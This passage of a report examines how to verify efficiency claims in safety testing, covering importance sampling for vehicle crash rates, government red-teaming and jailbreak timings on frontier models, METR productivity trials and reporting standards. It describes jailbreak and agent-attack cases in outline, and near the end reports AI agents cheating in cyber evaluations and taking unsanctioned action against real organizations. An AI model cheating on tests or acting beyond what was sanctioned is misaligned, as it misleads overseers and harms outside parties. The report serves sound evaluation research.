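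*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, puts the probability of a crash at between one in a billion and one in a million per time step, which is much shorter than a trip. At the lower end, estimating the probability with a 10 percent error would take 100 billion steps. The paper concludes that even extremely large sets of driving data give noisy estimates of crash probability.

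### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids most of these trials by making dangerous events common in the test and then correcting for it. The tester weights each trial by its probability in ordinary driving divided by its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the trials that ended in a crash, divided by the number of all trials. An event the tester made 5,000 times as common counts for one five-thousandth as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

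Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and one in 100 of these cut-ins causes a crash. That makes one crash per million trips. The tester programs the simulator to produce a cut-in on half of all trips.

| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Trips that end in a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
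| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002 ÷ 200 = 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Trips for a 10% error | 100 million | About 20,000 |

Both methods need about 100 crashes to reach a 10 percent error, but importance sampling produces them 5,000 times as fast. Another team with the same simulator can recalculate this ratio, whereas "weeks to hours" depends on someone's memory of how long the job used to take.

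Real traffic is harder because a crash can develop from many small decisions by many drivers. In an influential 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars to make dangerous maneuvers at the moments when these mattered most. They reported that this made the testing of automated vehicles 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds this approach into a wider safety assessment, using it to estimate an automated vehicle's crash rate in a simulation of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. The simulator scores each maneuver by multiplying how often human drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. It then makes one nearby car more likely to choose high-scoring maneuvers, while the rest of the traffic drives normally. A follow-up, *Behavioral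 Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes the method in detail.

These speed-ups apply only to running trials. Building and checking the traffic model takes as long as before, though a company can then use the same model to test each new version of its software.

An automated red-teamer also makes failures common, but without the reweighting. To estimate from its success rate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, a tester would need to know how likely ordinary users are to send each prompt. Traffic engineers can measure how often drivers cut in, but nobody has a comparable figure for a newly generated attack.

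### When the estimate fails

If the simulator is wrong, more trials only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose drivers really cut in on one trip in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000. The true crash rate is then five per million, but the simulation still gives an estimate of one per million, with an error of 10 percent. That error measures only random variation between simulator runs.

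*TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used for the Mcity tests, points out that tests built from a fixed list of scenarios can't give a reliable crash rate, because the list doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs on the road. The 2025 Mcity study reports that its simulated traffic produces realistic crash rates and types of crash. This is a valuable check on the simulated human drivers, but it can't confirm that the simulator reproduces every way an automated vehicle might fail.

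A hazard that the test rarely samples can distort the result even when the simulator is accurate. Suppose the car in the example also has a sensor fault that causes one crash per million trips without any cut-in, so the true rate is two per million. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 trips in the test have no cut-in, so the fault has a 1 percent chance of causing a crash during the test. In the other 99 percent of tests, the tester will report about one crash per million and believe the figure is accurate to within 10 percent. When a test does include such a crash, the crash's large weight raises the estimate to about 100 per million. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but in almost every individual test it is wrong by half or more.

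This is a practical concern for automated vehicles because the 2026 paper uses a model of human driving to predict which maneuvers will cause a crash. The method works well if the vehicle has trouble in the same situations as people do. But a vehicle that brakes for shadows or misreads a road sign may crash in traffic that a human driver would find easy, and the simulator is unlikely to sample those situations more often. Testers can reduce the risk by running part of the test in ordinary traffic and by looking for single crashes with very large weights, which suggest that the test samples similar crashes too rarely.

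Neither precaution helps with a hazard that the simulator doesn't include. If the simulator gives the vehicle the exact position of every other car, no number of trials will reveal that its cameras fail in low sun. Engineers decide what to simulate partly from their hazard analysis, so a hazard that a team and its language model both leave off the worksheet may also be missing from the simulation.

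## Independent evidence and the limits of self-reported figures

Outsiders can't recalculate most companies' figures for automated red-teaming, though they can recalculate a speed-up from importance sampling. Independent evaluators have less to gain from a large figure than the companies do. They have measured in some detail how well AI models withstand attack, but have published very little on how much labor automation saves.

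### Expert hours to a successful attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models by posing as an attacker, and has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two tests on systems released six months apart. Both concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. On the first system, experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. On the second, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI had not published a second edition of the report by late November 2026.

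In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI red team's work, Davies gives two more comparisons and calls the time to a successful attack "a pretty rough metric".

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |
| One system, biological misuse against other harmful requests | 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
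| Recent systems from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The UK government presented the first result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that one replaced the other. If they came from different companies, part of the gap may reflect how much effort each company puts into safeguards. Each of the two times also comes from a single successful attack. If every minute of attacking had the same small chance of success, two equally strong defenses would show a gap this large about 5 percent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation in this case, because a public attack already worked on the first system.

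The time needed for a successful attack depends on the tester as well as the defense. If AISI's experts became twice as fast in those six months, the second defense was about 84 times as hard to break as the first, rather than 42 times. The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public attack.

This makes the figures hard to use as a human baseline. If a new tool broke a defense in 30 minutes, it would be 14 times faster than AISI's experts were on the second system but three times slower than they were on the first. Its maker could quote either comparison, but neither would mean much unless the tool had attacked the same defense as the experts.

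The automated search in AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* succeeded against an Anthropic defense that human testers had fully broken only once in about 3,700 hours, but the search took months to develop. If six people worked on it full time for three months, development took about 3,100 hours of labor, not much less than the human testing. AISI would save labor later, by reusing the search on other defenses.

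Other evaluators report costs or success rates instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each of four models reliably under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost figures have the same limitation as time figures, because a cheaper attack method would lower them even if the model stayed the same.

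The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a testing company, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on each of 54 models. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7 percent on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If every attempt on a model had the same chance, an attacker would need an average of about 18 attempts to succeed on the first and 71 on the second. Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions and runs its benchmarks on each new release. The tracker is a good way to compare models, but it holds the testing method fixed, so it can't show whether one method is more efficient than another.

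### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested products from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, and it later attacked the released version.

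CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

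A count of findings per hour would have undervalued this work. CAISI combined two apparently harmless bugs, and a tool that reported them separately might have rated both as minor. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities, so this was AI-assisted red-teaming by an outsider. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the team worked or whether the AI saved any.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. It had access to prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their restrictions, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. At AISI's request, OpenAI also switched off some protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI tested with manual and automated methods and reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities,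 and OpenAI made fixes between rounds of testing.

OpenAI says that by the end of the testing, universal jailbreaks required sophisticated techniques, and that developing them set off many warnings that would probably have led to a ban for an ordinary user. OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards. It reports only the hours for that work and only the number of findings for AISI's, so readers cannot calculate findings per hour for either.

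Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's classifiers and found a range of weaknesses before and after release. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The government testers also built an automated system that turned a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one. Anthropic's account doesn't compare the system's labor or cost with those of manual testing.

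The testers had access to models with and without safeguards, documents about earlier vulnerabilities, and the classifiers' scores. Anthropic says this access let them concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly". As with Anvil, it also makes the time they took less representative of what an attacker would need. A company that compares its own tool with outside testers should therefore give both the same access, or at least state the difference.

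These accounts are good evidence that outsiders can find serious problems that companies missed. But they are only partly independent, because the companies wrote them. For example, readers learn about the dozen reports to OpenAI mainly from OpenAI's description.

### The nearest thing to an outside check

No outside group appears to have repeated a company's comparison between its automated red-teamer and human testers. To repeat OpenAI's comparison for GPT-Red or Anthropic's for Anvil, outsiders would need access to both the red-teamer and the model it attacked, as well as human testers willing to spend weeks setting a new baseline.

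The closest substitute concerns AI research in general. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, staffing, computing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

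The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes models from other companies. The team came from outside the company and had far more access than a journalist or customer would get. It seems reasonable to assume at least as much uncertainty in a single speed-up figure that a company has calculated for itself.

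Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence affected. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of material they can't see. This is still better than trusting the company alone, because METR has no product whose sales would benefit from a favorable result.

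### Why sincere estimates can be wrong

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them even when they have no reason to exaggerate. The best-known evidence is METR's randomized trial of 16 software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

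| Effect of AI on time per task | Change |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The 95 percent interval for the measured effect ran from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the data are consistent with a very small slowdown but not with a 20 percent saving.

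The measured times were also self-reported. Developers recorded how long they spent on each task, and the researchers compared the averages for tasks with and without AI. The developers could have timed their work accurately and still misjudged the effect of AI, because they had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it.

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it would take 119 minutes with AI at the slowdown measured in the trial. A developer who believes AI saved 20 percent of the time must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8), which is almost 50 percent too long.

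An error of this size matters more for modest claims than for large ones. If a process engineer says that AI halved the time for a hazard study, but overestimates the old time by 49 percent, the true saving is about 26 percent. If a red team says that it works 40 times faster but makes the same mistake, it still works about 27 times faster. Misjudging the baseline could explain much of a modest saving, but not a change from weeks to hours. Errors in the larger claims are more likely to come from comparing different jobs or leaving out the time for set-up and checking.

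The trial is only an analogy for red-teaming. Its developers knew their projects extremely well and used AI from early 2025 as an assistant, while an automated red-teamer can make thousands of attempts on its own. The 19 percent slowdown therefore cannot be used to estimate how fast such a system works. Red teams may still have the same difficulty estimating how long a job would have taken by hand, especially if they have not worked that way for a year.

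### The follow-up and the people who left

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

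METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

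Selective task submission can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the second group, the experiment will show no time saving, even though the submitted tasks were properly randomized.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably encouraged people to leave. Other problems were unrelated to pay. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

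A trial of red-teamers would probably have the same difficulties. Nearly everyone in the survey by Yu and colleagues already used AI for penetration testing, so a group without it would be working in an unfamiliar way. It would also be unclear how many hours a tester should report after starting an automated run and spending the next three hours on another project.

METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) didn't ask anyone to give up AI. All participants had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster, and the researchers randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

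A fixed task stops participants from choosing work that suits the AI. Red-team researchers could use the same design by giving everyone the same model to attack and randomly assigning each person an old or a new tool. The result would show how much the new tool improves on the old one, which would help a team decide whether to upgrade. It wouldn't show how much time either tool saves compared with manual work, so it couldn't confirm a claim of "weeks to hours".

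### Faster work and more valuable work

AI can also change which tasks people choose to do. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed. For value, three versions of the question gave median gains between 1.4-fold and twofold.

A reported speed-up can overstate how much AI helped even when the time estimates behind it are accurate. Suppose a red-teamer would need 30 hours to investigate a serious weakness by hand. With AI, the investigation takes 20 hours, and the red-teamer spends another two hours producing reworded prompts that would have taken 100 hours to write by hand. The work takes 22 hours instead of 130, which is a speed-up of 5.9. But the investigation, which was the important job, is only 1.5 times faster, and nobody would have spent 100 hours on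 the prompts without AI.

A developer should ask how long the team would have taken to learn the same things by hand. The same question applies to the thousands of prompts that Microsoft generated for one category of harm.

METR's survey doesn't accurately measure either kind of gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

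METR's staff reported lower gains than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have corrected too far. METR leans toward the first explanation but can't rule out the second. Expectations can therefore push an estimate down as well as up, so skeptics' guesses also call for caution.

### Choosing what to publish and what to compare

A company can mislead readers even if every measurement it publishes is accurate. Suppose a tool is no better than human testers, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a convincing advantage by luck. If the company runs ten independent comparisons, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look like a success. If it publishes only a successful one, readers can't tell that it ran the others.

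Selective publication also inflates real advantages. A tool that is twice as fast as people on average may be five times as fast on one kind of target and slower on another. The company's marketing staff will prefer the fivefold result. Gray Swan says it publishes every result from its benchmarks. This is a useful precaution, but outsiders still can't see whether a company abandoned a benchmark before using it publicly.

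The company making the claim also chooses the baseline. A weak baseline can be a beginner, an expert with less access, an outdated tool or a manual process that no competent team would use. The baseline may even be missing, as the vendor case studies show. Paying for a human test doesn't fully solve the problem, since the company also decides whom to hire, how long they work and whether their pay rewards the same findings as the tool's score.

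Testers also choose what counts as success. Dreadnode's success rate on Llama Scout ranged from 59 to 85 percent, depending on the definition. A company that picks a definition after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the highest rate.

Setting a goal in advance helps only if the goal specifies the measure. Anthropic published its goal for Anvil months before judging the result, which made the goal harder to change afterward, but did not specify whether severity or variety counted. A more precise goal would have included the scoring method and the minimum difference that counted.

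Commercial interest makes all these choices harder to trust. A tool maker wants customers to replace manual work with its product, and an AI developer wants them to believe that its models have passed thorough testing. These motives can affect the published figures even if nobody invents a number. Staff are likely to look for errors in the test when a result is disappointing, but may announce a good result without the same check.

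Outsiders also have interests. A government that funds an evaluator may want to show that safeguards are improving, as the UK announcement of a 40-fold gain did, and academic researchers benefit from surprising results. Their claims therefore need the same information about method. Having several evaluators helps because they are less likely to share reasons for preferring a particular answer.

### The case for secrecy

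Companies can reasonably resist demands for more openness, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it before the developer fixes the weakness. AISI, which has no product to protect, also withheld some technical details and the text of its attacks when it published its automated search. In tests about biological or chemical weapons, even the questions may reveal something useful.

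Companies also have to do much of the work themselves, because they have the unreleased model and may need an answer before an outside team could sign a contract. If they had to wait for an independent study before using an automated red-teamer, they would release models after fewer tests.

These are good reasons to keep attacks private and to test internally, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of person-hours, the experience of the human testers or the share of apparent successes that failed a check. An attacker gains little by learning that two reviewers spent 60 hours reading replies. Query counts are more sensitive because they could help an attacker estimate how much persistence a safeguard can withstand, but Anthropic has already published many of them for Anvil.

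Outside testers are unable to test an unreleased system only because the company controls access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave government testers prototypes of their safeguards. A company could similarly let an institute watch a comparison between its AI red-teamer and human testers, check the original records, and publish a short statement on whether the figures were correct, without making any attacks public.

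Competition is a separate motive for secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company may have good reasons to protect its research, but those reasons don't make an unverified figure more reliable, so readers can still give it less weight.

### What a checkable claim needs

To check an efficiency claim, a reader needs enough information to recalculate it and to see what would change the result. The table lists seven items to disclose, with figures from an invented comparison between a team of testers and an automated tool.

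| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Four experienced testers, who attacked the same version of a chatbot with the same access as the tool, for 40 hours each |
| Budgets | At most 500 requests per scenario on each side, and $900 in model fees for each run of the tool |
| Person-hours | For the testers, 160 hours of attacking and 20 of checking and reporting; for each run of the tool, 20 hours of set-up and 70 of checking and reporting; 600 hours to build the tool |
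| Judge | Two people who didn't know which side had produced a reply, and who disagreed on 8 percent of replies before discussing them |
| Definition of success | Written criteria with borderline examples, dated before the test |
| Failures | 50 scenarios, of which the testers broke 24 and the tool broke 30 in a typical run, with a list of those that neither side broke |
| Repeat runs | Five runs of the tool, which broke between 26 and 33 scenarios |

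If each attack run took three hours, the company could announce a 13-fold speed-up over a 40-hour week of testing. From the table, a reader can also calculate that the testers spent 7.5 person-hours per broken scenario (180 ÷ 24), compared with three when using the tool (90 ÷ 30), so the tool reduced labor by a factor of 2.5. Across the five runs, the factor ranges from about 2.2 to 2.75.

Including the 600 hours of development changes the result again. If the company uses the tool in ten campaigns, each campaign's share is 60 hours, and the gain falls to 1.5-fold. If it uses the tool only once, the labor comes to 23 hours per broken scenario, about three times as much as for the testers. All these figures describe the same test, but without the disclosures a reader would know only that something took three hours instead of a week.

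AISI's findings show why budgets and judging belong on the list. In 2026, AISI found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changed its measured ability and even how fast the field seemed to be progressing. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so an automatic record of completed tasks may include some that the agent completed by cheating. Readers need to know how the evaluators looked for cheating and how they handled the cases they found.

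Accidents should count as failures. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The time spent investigating such an incident is part of the total time the test takes.

### How existing standards compare

Published standards cover much of this list, but mainly for other purposes. STREAM, a 2025 proposal for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to describe the test, the grading, how they got the model to perform well, and the human baseline. These details would improve any comparison between people and an automated red-teamer. But STREAM concerns what a model can do, so a developer could follow it without reporting how much labor it took to run the test.

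The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in November 2026. It resembles the CVSS scale that security specialists use for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Like Anthropic's draft scale, it rates a jailbreak's added capability, scope and ease of use. A shared scale would help readers compare two serious findings with twenty minor ones, which a count can't do. The proposed scale doesn't cover how long the findings took or how many attempts failed.

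CONSORT, a long-established standard for reporting randomized trials in medicine, is a closer model. Researchers who follow it state the main outcome they chose in advance, explain any later changes, account for everyone who dropped out and name the trial's funders. Much of the standard would apply directly to a trial comparing red-teamers who use different tools. The record of who dropped out would be especially useful, because METR's follow-up shows how much a result can depend on people and tasks that never entered the experiment.

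A standard for red-teaming efficiency would also have to deal with problems that are rare in drug trials. The tool may change during the test, and its developers may have trained it on earlier human attacks. One run can produce thousands of results that all depend on the same idea. Researchers would need to record the version of every model, the source of the starting attacks and the number of independent runs, as well as the hours everyone worked.
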